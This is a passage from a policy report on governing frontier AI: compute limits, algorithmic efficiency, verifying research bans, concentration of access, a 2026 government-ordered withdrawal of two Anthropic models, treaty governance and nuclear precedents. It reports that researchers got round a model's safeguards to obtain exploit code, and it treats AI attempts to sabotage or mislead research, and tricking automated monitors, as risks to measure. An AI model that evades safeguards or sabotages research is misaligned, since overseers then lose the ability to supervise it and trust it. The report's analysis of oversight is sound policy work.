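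Such reports would remove much of the guesswork about compute that makes Scher's lines so erratic. They should cover post-training as well as pre-training, and the compute that went into any larger model used as a teacher. Otherwise the authority would have better data than outside researchers but repeat their mistakes. It could begin by checking Scher's forecast that by 29 September 2026 someone would match a certain DeepSeek model with about a twentieth of its 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A critic of the method predicted about a thirteenth, and company records could show which forecast was closer.

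Chan and colleagues think leading companies might publish their efficiency gains to advertise their skill. But if the authority used these reports to tighten its limits, each company would have a reason to understate its progress. The authority would therefore need to check the reports against training records or its own tests.

Patel and Han's experiment is a working example of such a test. They trained a model on each combination of seven model recipes and seven datasets, then gave all 49 models the same set of questions. Each training run used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, 16 H100s could repeat all the runs in about three hours, although small models rarely use chips so efficiently and tuning would add to the work.

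An authority could afford a much larger version. With 1,000 H100s, it could run the same grid at 10²² FLOP per model in about six days. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate at close to that scale, so the test would replace their most doubtful step with a measurement. A few such tests would probably do more to settle the dispute than ten more studies of published models.

The authority would need the companies' unpublished methods, since a test of public ones would miss what the leaders keep secret. Testing them would also show the authority which methods work best at scale, which a rival or a secret project would want to know. The jointly guarded data centre that Baker and colleagues propose for checking training runs would also suit these tests. The results would depend partly on the test questions. In Patel and Han's experiment, a dataset rich in computer code and legal opinions did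 badly, probably because the questions covered neither subject.

Neither method gives much warning of a sudden acceleration. If AI systems took over most of the research, last year's rate could be a poor guide to this year's. Several of Chan and colleagues' other measures are meant to show this coming:

| Measure | What an increase might mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | AI could do more of the work | tests leave out long and messy projects |
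| Share of compute used to run models inside the company | AI is doing more of the work | companies need a system for classifying use |
| Share of research spending that goes on compute | machines are replacing staff | it also rises when a company simply buys more chips |
| AI's part in major research decisions | people have less control | it depends on staff opinion and is commercially sensitive |
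| Attempts by AI to sabotage or mislead research | the company needs closer supervision | nobody counts the attempts that succeed unnoticed |

Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments for all of these except the test scores, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would be enough to adjust a limit, but not to decide whether a particular company had broken one. No measure is convincing alone, but if efficiency, internal use of models and spending on compute rose together, the authority would have good reason to review its limits early.

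### How much compute new ideas need

If measurements showed that algorithmic gains were eroding a limit too fast, the authority might try to restrict the research behind those gains. The easiest way would be to deny researchers the chips for their experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested how well this would work by examining 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

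About half of the 36 algorithmic advances would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft exempts from declaration. The experiments behind the original Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no computing in total, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Some of those nine still needed many chips for a short time. Testing one method for spreading training across a cluster took hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

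Barnett concludes that a limit on hardware alone would not dramatically slow research, and that American export controls probably do little to slow it in China. A limit might work better in future, because innovations that need a significant amount of compute are needing more of it. The total compute used to develop each one has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If this continues, a typical one will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and use about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

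The study counts only the experiments that researchers published when they introduced an idea. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, post-training, and the secret work of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Actual research therefore uses much more compute than the study counts. But researchers with fewer chips would plan their experiments more carefully and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

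A small team may invent a method on eight chips but be unable to tell that it is valuable, because its advantage appears only in large models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites industry researchers who report that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large ones. Secret research on a few chips is likely to continue under any cap, but it would be slower and more wasteful than research at a large company.

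### Checking that researchers have stopped

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how governments could enforce a research ban like the one in the MIRI draft. It lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of the mechanisms discourage or prevent research rather than verify compliance.

| Group | Number | Examples | Cost to privacy and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | small for whistleblowing, large for most of the others |
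| Watching declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitored computers, approval before publication | heavy for the researchers concerned |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | review of training methods, screening of questions to models, lists of approved models | reaches ordinary users of AI |
| Stopping the spread | 3 | preventing the development or release of models that can do AI research, keeping methods secret | restricts publication and open-weight models |

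Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably find the most secret projects. Governments could pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Search warrants would need an international judge to be credible, and even a strong legal right to inspect may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member state, but none has ever done so.

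This group also includes the weakest proposal, lie detector tests for researchers and officials. Scientists have not shown that these tests are reliable for screening. Scher argues that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but it could also ruin an honest researcher's career.

Companies that had declared themselves would be much easier to watch. An AI system could read all their code and research notes and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets better than human inspectors could. Someone would still have to confirm that the system saw everything and that nobody had tricked it. Permanent auditors would have a precedent in the full-time inspectors that the United States has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. More intrusive options include recording what researchers do on their computers or requiring them to work in secure rooms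 without their own phones.

Requiring approval before publication would do the most damage to science. AI researchers constantly share code and results, often before they know what the work will be used for. An inspector would have to guess whether a new method for analysing medical scans might also improve a general-purpose model. Automated screening could speed up decisions but would not make that guess easier.

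Checks on declared chips are the most promising group because they rely on detecting a method's use rather than its discovery. Inspectors would check training code for new methods, as in the MIRI draft. A secret project might invent a method on a few hidden chips, but it could not use that method in a registered data centre without inspectors noticing. If the best methods bring most of their gains at large scale, this check would remove most of the value of secret research. It works only if the authority has found nearly all the large clusters.

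Screening what people ask AI models to do would affect many people who are not researchers. Companies already run such filters for other kinds of misuse, so adding this one would take little technical work. It would still be a large political step, since a foreign inspector would need proof that the filter covered everyone's conversations. The closest precedent for restricting chips to approved models is the copy protection on films and software, which has a poor record.

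Scher guesses that a credible ban would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and investors obey the law. This reasoning is sound for companies, which need staff, customers and capital, but less so for a government running its own secret project. The paper also warns that officials could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

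An authority could reduce this danger by starting with rewards for whistleblowers, automated code review at a few large companies, and checks on large training runs. These would probably deliver much of the benefit of a research ban. Broad surveillance of individual scientists would add less, because half the known innovations needed too little hardware for anyone to detect.

### When AI does the research

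Most of these methods assume that research needs people and that any of them might report it. Probably no more than tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models, and AI companies are trying to automate their work. Amodei said in 2026 that some of the best engineers he had met now handed almost all their coding to AI.

Automation would make declared companies easier to inspect. An AI system can leave a record of everything it does, and constant monitoring of software raises fewer objections than constant monitoring of employees. But secret projects would become much harder to find, because a government could copy a capable model onto hidden chips and set it to work without recruiting anyone who might inform on it. Scher regards unknown data centres as the hardest problem because they are all a violator needs once AI can do the research.

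Researchers disagree about how much automation would speed up research. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that even millions of virtual researchers might struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) expects shortages of data to slow the acceleration without stopping it. If either is right, the authority would have some time to react, but neither gives a figure it could use for planning.

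Scher proposes stopping developers from building models that can do AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of their training data and testing the finished models. Limiting code would make the models worse at programming, one of their most valuable uses, and nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability. The proposal also comes late, because companies already use their models for much of this work. If one of these models could do the research alone, the authority would have to keep every copy off unmonitored chips.

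## Would control of access spread power or concentrate it?

The efficiency gains that weaken a limit on compute also affect who can build advanced AI. If capable models become cheaper to train each year, more people can train them, and power might spread without an authority's help, although the richest developers can use the same gains to build even better models.

### Why cheaper training helps leaders too

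Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, h(i), and training methods determine how well a model trained with those operations performs:

p = a(h(i))

Training methods and hardware both improve over time, so training a model to a given level of performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a given budget buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach new abilities first.

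Suppose a new ability needs 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods, and better methods triple everyone's efficiency each year. Three developers have fixed amounts of compute:

| Developer | FLOP available | Time until it can build the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company | 10²⁶ | 8 months |
| Mid-sized company | 10²⁵ | 2.7 years |
| University group | 10²³ | 6.9 years |

If one developer has B times as much compute as another, and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of r each year, the second developer reaches a given capability log B ÷ log r years after the first. For a tenfold difference in compute, with efficiency tripling each year, the delay is 2.1 years. Faster progress shortens the delay, but when the second developer reaches that capability, the leader can still train a model worth ten times as much compute.

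In practice, leading companies also increase their spending. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. If the leader in the example triples its compute each year, the mid-sized company still waits 2.7 years for the ability, but by then the leader can train a model equivalent to one that used 200 times the compute the ability first required.

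The example also assumes that a better method helps everyone equally, but the Transformer helped large developers more. By Forethought's figures, a developer with 10¹⁷ FLOP gained nearly five times as much from it as one with 10¹⁵.

Suppose efficiency triples each year for the leader but only doubles for the mid-sized company, and their compute stays fixed. The company then has to wait 4.3 years to meet the requirement, by which time the leader exceeds it by a factor of almost 60. So when efficiency gains depend on scale, large developers pull further ahead even if they keep nothing secret. Leading companies also publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, which widens the gap further.

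Followers can catch up if leaders' performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so expensive ones soon had little advantage over cheap ones. Even then, a leader may keep its customers, for example by building its model into office software they already use.

### How far open-weight models are behind

The real delay has been much shorter than in these examples. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched each major open-weight model's score. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for the best closed model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives similar figures for general ability and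 a longer delay for hacking skills.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability, average (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking skills, best open model (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| General ability, best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 177 days |

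Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number for the gap hides which abilities are behind, and the figure for hacking supports this. The ranking also changes quickly. In October, Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that only one closed model scored higher than Kimi on another index. By early December, after new closed models came out, Kimi was 11 to 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Part of that change may come from a new version of the index.

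If efficiency triples each year, a 93-day delay corresponds to only a 1.3-fold gap in compute. If the leaders also triple their compute each year, the gap is 1.75-fold. Moonshot's real disadvantage is surely larger, since Chinese companies together owned about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Followers most likely keep the delay this short by copying published methods and training on the answers of closed models. Companies may have stronger models they haven't released, as Raschka notes, so the true delay is probably longer.

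Pilz and colleagues are right that large developers usually reach new capabilities first, but their basic model is a poor guide to how long that lead lasts, because it assumes that developers can use only AI models they have trained themselves. In practice, a few well-funded companies spread access by publishing the models they train, though they could stop doing so.

Hardware still limits who benefits from open-weight models. Amazon Ergo, the best American one, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 14 H100s, which together cost roughly $430,000 at 2025 prices. Individuals have to wait for smaller models, though Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models within a year.

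Dangerous abilities spread in the same way. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. Pilz and colleagues want the leading developers to use their head start to build defences, but they doubt this will work in fields such as biotechnology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage.

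### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Developers already decide who may use their most capable closed models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It sold Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and exceptional hacking ability, only to a small group of partners that would use it to defend software. Anthropic planned to offer Mythos 5 to more customers through a "trusted access program".

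Three days later, the US government overrode these choices. Researchers at Amazon had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Within about a day, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an order under export control law.

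The order barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. It covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

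Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 without notice for more than 18 days. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers. The practical damage was probably limited, because most customers had used the model for only three days and could return to Anthropic's older models or switch to a competitor. Losing a model after years of use would be much worse.

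Access returned in stages, starting with American organisations. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed off (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users worldwide regained it on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change.

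Anthropic made several concessions. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious ways round its safeguards, and some of its compute for testing and research. On 30 June the company was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, American and foreign.

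The order may have achieved little for security. When Anthropic tested eight other models, including a Chinese one, all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic is an interested party, but its test is easy to repeat. Rasser reports that it is unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's claims before the government acted. Amazon develops rival models and rents Anthropic much of the compute Anthropic uses. That is a good reason to have someone else check the evidence, though it doesn't prove bad faith.

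Politics may also have played a part. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the government used its models. Rasser says some people would call the order retaliation, but his argument doesn't depend on whether it was. The legal basis was uncertain, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server does not take the software out of the country. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

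One government could already cut off the world's access to a leading model with a single letter, and it had no published standard for doing so. A global authority might use such a power more fairly, but it could also do more damage if its orders applied to suppliers in every country.

### Competition in models, chips and cloud services

Customers who lost access to Fable 5 had good alternatives because many companies develop AI models. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers offering the best performance at some price point rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a model usually keeps that lead for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Total bills may still rise, because AI agents process far more text per task.

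Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China, so other countries have a choice of suppliers but little control over them. The OECD warns that selective access to the most capable models could favour large companies in fields such as cybersecurity and finance. Anthropic's small group of Mythos 5 partners is an example, although the company had a security reason for limiting access.

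Competition is much weaker further up the supply chain, where one or a few companies dominate most steps. Their large market shares don't prove that they behave unfairly, and the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) notes that such shares may be a reward for innovation.

Customers also find it hard to switch suppliers. Many have long contracts, some cloud companies charge them to move their data elsewhere, and programs written for Nvidia's software may need extensive changes to run on other chips. During a shortage, suppliers can put their own projects or favoured partners first. But shortages can also help newcomers. Several smaller data centre operators have won large orders because customers would take any capacity they could find. Competition authorities in OECD countries have taken little enforcement action so far.

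The authority would be more likely to create a new monopoly by controlling access to models than by rationing chips. A few suppliers and governments already decide who gets chips, and rationing would transfer those decisions to the authority. Deciding who could use each model would instead give one body control over a market that now has many competitors.

### How the authority could become a monopolist

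If a country can ask three suppliers for compute, and each independently refuses one time in five, all three will refuse less than 1% of the time. A single authority that refused one request in twenty would refuse less often than any one of those suppliers, but it would leave the country without compute about six times as often. Today's suppliers are less independent than this, because one American rule can bind several of them at once, but a single authority would remove whatever choice remains.

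A global authority might also favour its founding members, much as the United States favoured American companies over most foreign ones in both the Diffusion Framework and the November 2026 rule. But the United States was acting alone. In an international body, other members might block such favouritism if the voting rules let them.

Compliance costs could protect large companies even if the rules treated everyone equally. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so its reported cost implies a price of up to $100 million for 10²⁵ FLOP. If safety tests, security and paperwork cost $1 million for each training run, they would add 1% to the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at that price, and 10% to the cost of a 10²⁴ FLOP run. A 10²² FLOP run would cost only $100,000, so compliance would cost ten times as much as the training.

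The $1 million is an assumption, but large fixed costs are realistic. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, and internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours testing them. Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would spare small developers such costs. The MIRI draft requires approval from 10²² FLOP, so to spare them too, it would need a much simpler procedure for small runs, or the authority would have to pay for the checks.

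The MIRI draft could also preserve the leaders' advantage, because it would stop anyone from building a better model than theirs. The five American companies that own most of the world's compute could run far more copies than anyone else. But if the halt had begun on 3 December 2026, the public would still have had Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 93 days behind. The halt would therefore have frozen a lead that was fairly small for most purposes, but larger for hacking. In return, it would stop any company from building superintelligence and gaining a much larger lead, which is a good trade for anyone who thinks such a lead is close.

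Capture is harder to guard against. An agency is captured when it serves the companies it regulates, or whoever appoints its officials, at the public's expense. The authority would depend on AI companies for experts, figures on algorithmic efficiency and access to models. The OECD warns that large, vertically integrated companies may lobby for regulation that favours them.

Rasser replies that having no proper agency is worse. In June, the government acted on one company's claims because it had no trusted process for testing them, and he calls this "the very definition of capture". He proposes an American agency with its own resources, emergency powers set out in law and safeguards against capture. An agency that can test a model itself is harder to mislead. But an international body would also have to resist its most powerful member states, and technical staff alone could not protect it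 from a government that controlled its budget or its supply of chips.

### What could happen without an authority

Scher and colleagues fear that a handful of people could control superintelligence if companies stay on their present course. Pilz and colleagues describe less extreme ways a small lead could become lasting power. The first company to build a valuable new ability would have no competitors until others caught up, and could use the profits to buy more compute. In trading, law or entertainment, being slightly better than a competitor may be enough to win. A leader could also use its best models to improve chips and algorithms, and so increase its lead.

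The OECD's figures don't show power concentrating among model developers, since the leading positions change hands every few months. But the figures cover only models on sale, so they would miss the results if one company automated its research and kept them secret. The evidence of concentrated power is stronger in chips and cloud services, and in the US government's control over them. Open-weight models don't remove that control, because people need chips to run them.

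Doing nothing would leave a good deal of power with a few companies and one state, but other governments and developers would still be free to build alternatives, which a worldwide ban would prevent. An authority that certified states and supervised large training runs would restrict this freedom less than one that approved every customer.

### Rules that could limit the authority's power

Five rules could make monopolised access less likely. Several existing plans and laws contain at least part of one.

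| Rule | Closest existing version | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for access | Belfield's plan; Trager and colleagues' certificates; the American rule on sales to China | less freedom to respond to unexpected dangers |
| A guaranteed minimum | O'Keefe's and Stauffacher's plans for sharing, without a fixed amount | money, and a weaker penalty for breaking the rules |
| A cap on any holder's share | the Diffusion Framework's limits on about 120 countries | lost economies of scale |
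| Appeal to an independent tribunal | the international judge Scher suggests for search warrants | delay, and the exposure of secret evidence |
| Separate bodies for monitoring and allocation | Belfield's agency and chip agreement | duplicated staff and slower decisions |

Published criteria are the easiest of these measures to adopt. Participants in a discussion among competition officials also wanted clear conditions of access, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2026). After the June withdrawal, Anthropic proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, Amazon's technique would have scored very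 low on the first.

A published scale like this could have prevented a worldwide shutdown over a minor flaw. But Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sell AI models. The authority should have independent researchers test any such scale before adopting it, or the companies would in effect be writing their own rules.

Guaranteeing countries a minimum amount of compute would be relatively inexpensive. Giving 1,000 H100s to each of the 118 countries that the UN found were outside the main AI initiatives would cost about $3.7 billion at 2025 prices, excluding buildings and electricity. These chips would make up about 0.25% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2026. Under the MIRI draft, they would have to be in monitored data centres, because each country's share could reach the banned level of training compute in under 12 days. The OECD warns that public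 spending on compute can strengthen the companies that already dominate, which is a reason to buy from several suppliers.

It is harder to decide whether a country that broke the rules would keep its guaranteed minimum of compute. Keeping it would take away part of the authority's strongest penalty, but a guarantee that could be withdrawn would do little to reassure a government that feared unfair treatment. One compromise is to protect enough compute for hospitals, universities and public services, and withhold only compute beyond that.

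Caps on market share look least practical. Google held about 5 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 20% limit would have forced it to give up a million. It could have transferred those chips to a partner and rented them back. OpenAI already rents nearly all its compute, so the authority would have to count use as well as ownership. A 50% limit for countries would require the United States to give up nearly a third of its compute, which it would almost certainly refuse.

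A tribunal would have to work quickly. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s can finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days, so an ordinary court case would end long after the training. The tribunal could suspend the run while it decided, but the company's expensive chips would then stand idle even if the company won. A fixed deadline of a few days, with compensation for wrongful orders, would limit that cost. The judges would also need to see secret evidence, or a government could win any case by refusing to reveal what it knew.

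Separating monitoring from allocation would keep inspectors from using access to chips as a bargaining tool. Belfield's plan formally separates the two, but members would sell chips only to states the agency had certified, so refusing a certificate would have almost the same effect as refusing chips. The separation would protect a state much better if the tribunal could overturn a refusal to certify.

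## Who would govern the authority, and would states comply?

Published criteria and a right of appeal restrain an authority only while its members uphold them. The members' votes also decide whether it can inspect a powerful state or punish one. The plans and existing organisations differ widely on this:

| | Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | O'Keefe's Chips for Peace | WAICO | International Atomic Energy Agency |
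|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | any state; the council starts with the United States and China | the United States and its allies first, then states that accept the rules | 37 signatories; open to others with the Council's approval | about 180 states, with a board of 35 |
| Voting | consensus of the council | formal procedures to restrain powerful members | consensus, otherwise two-thirds | majority, or two-thirds on matters such as the budget |
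| Veto | each council member | – | none on paper | none on the board |
| Budget | council members pay | – | graded contributions, approved outside money, project income | graded contributions and voluntary gifts |
| Inspection rights | continuous checks at declared sites; challenge inspections if the council agrees | visits by the body's experts | none | regular visits to declared nuclear sites; wider access where a state has agreed to it |
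| Penalties | extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force as a last resort | expulsion and loss of chips | – | loss of assistance; a report to the UN Security Council |

WAICO's members could outvote China, but the organisation has no inspectors. The draft treaty provides for inspectors and severe penalties, but either the United States or China could block almost any decision. The IAEA's board can find a violation by majority vote, but only the Security Council, where five countries each hold a veto, can impose serious punishment. O'Keefe and Belfield's proposal doesn't rely on the Security Council, because chip suppliers can enforce the rules by stopping sales.

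### A council of two

Under the draft treaty, the council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who runs the technical body for a four-year term. The council acts only if both members agree, and either member can overturn the technical body's decisions. The council may invite other states to its discussions, but they have no vote, even on amendments to the treaty, which take effect once the council agrees.

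Scher and colleagues argue that a two-state council reflects where the power lies and, being small, can change the rules quickly. The council could admit more members, but each would bring another veto. For other states, the two members would hold a shared monopoly on access. Those states could leave the arrangement, but only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling their large chip clusters and chipmaking machines.

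If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General alone can immediately change the training limits, the size of cluster that states must declare or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lasts 30 days, after which it needs the council's approval. This power is necessary when methods improve suddenly, but it would let one official outlaw a line of research worldwide for a month. The draft has no rule on whether the Director-General could then renew the order.

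The veto weakens challenge inspections most. These need the council's consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty, since that needs consensus too. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared sites and its own intelligence services, but neither could compel the other to open an undeclared building to inspectors.

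The treaty lets a member act alone, including by force, on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council would review the attack, but the attacker could veto any criticism. So if the two main members fell out, they would have few options between a diplomatic complaint and sabotage or bombing.

The draft models these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention has a better rule. A requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The equivalent rule for a council of two would let an inspection proceed unless both members objected.

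### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China claims it as Chinese territory and would not let it join a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Under their proposal, Taiwan would make a similar promise about AI and accept both routine and challenge inspections.

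This solves the problem of status but creates a commercial problem. Under the draft, the council must agree unanimously before a member can buy chipmaking machines, and outsiders are refused by default. China could therefore stop Taiwan from buying new lithography machines from the Netherlands. Taiwan would be giving its main adversary a say over its most important industry without having a vote itself. It would probably refuse unless the treaty guaranteed its replacement machines in advance.

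### The American plan of 1946

The United States proposed an even stronger authority for nuclear technology in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee led by David Lilienthal had concluded that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and many of the same plants could be used to produce electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions. If only an international authority could mine uranium and run the dangerous plants, any such plant run by a national government would be proof of a violation.

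Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to a UN commission on 14 June. The authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and license and inspect the rest. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls were working.

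The Soviet Union replied five days later with the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months, and would work out the controls afterwards. The two sides disagreed on three points:

- **The veto.** The United States and its friends had a majority at the UN, so the Soviet government saw the veto as its only protection.
- **Inspection.** Foreign inspectors would have travelled through a closed country and seen how weak it was after the war.
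- **The order of concessions.** The Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. The United States would not give up its bombs on the strength of a promise.

The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb.

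All three disputes would return in negotiations over AI. The draft treaty settles the first by giving both powers a veto, which would leave enforcement against either one weak. Satellites have made the second easier to resolve for large data centres, but they cannot show what the chips inside are computing. The third, over the order of concessions, is still unresolved. China would have to reveal its data centres, including any that hold smuggled chips, before it knew whether the United States would relax its export controls, and the United States would have to give up some of its advantage without knowing whether China had declared everything.

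The United States and China should find it easier to reach a deal than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed model, so the two countries are close enough in models, though not in chips, to trade concessions of similar value.

### What the IAEA can and cannot do

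The IAEA, which began work in 1957, is much weaker than the authority Baruch wanted. It inspects nuclear sites but does not own or run the industry. In the mid-2020s it had roughly 300 inspectors and a regular budget of a little over €400 million a year, more than a third of which went on safeguards. Scher and colleagues report that it also uses more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

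A strict AI treaty could need more than 30 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. If 1,000 data centres each had one American and one Chinese inspector on duty at all hours, the two countries would need 10,000 inspectors, because covering one post around the clock takes about five people. At $150,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion a year, the 2025 price of about 48,000 H100s. Governments could afford that, but recruiting 10,000 people who understand AI hardware would be harder. Cameras and sensors could replace many of the inspectors.

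The IAEA's record in Iran shows that inspection achieves little by itself. An opposition group exposed secret Iranian nuclear sites in 2002, and inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and a deal in which Iran reduced its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

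The Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. The United States left it in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Senate had never ratified the deal as a treaty, so President Trump could leave without congressional approval. Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

In June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined nine days later. Iran then cut off most of the inspectors' access, and the agency could no longer account for more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A wider war began in February 2026.

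Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that Iran was bombed in 2025 even though almost nobody doubted the inspectors' main findings. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched, but they could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments disagreed about whether they had. An AI inspector would face the same difficulty with a company that quietly turned off a safety feature to speed up its research.

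In Syria the agency missed the site. Israel bombed a building in the eastern desert in September 2007, and Syria cleared away the remains. Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, when they found particles of uranium, and then refused further access for years. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building was very likely an undeclared reactor. Its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

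The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has had similar trouble. Wasil notes that its members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 for violating the ban, but Russia protected Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, the body did not open an official investigation.

Both agencies were useful because they established facts that governments could act on, but whether governments acted depended on the great powers and their allies. An AI authority that could withhold chips would have a quicker penalty than either agency has, and it might work against most countries. It would not work against the United States, and it will work less well against China each year as China builds its own supply chain.

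### How quickly a state could break out

The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, to give other governments time to respond. Brundage calls this period the breakout time and warns that for some dangerous steps in AI it might be hours or minutes, though nobody knows.

By a rough estimate, a state that expelled inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s could break the MIRI draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within three hours and pass Belfield's threshold in about 12 days. The draft's procedures are fast by diplomatic standards. A state has five days to answer a complaint and must admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But even 2,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit in those six days.

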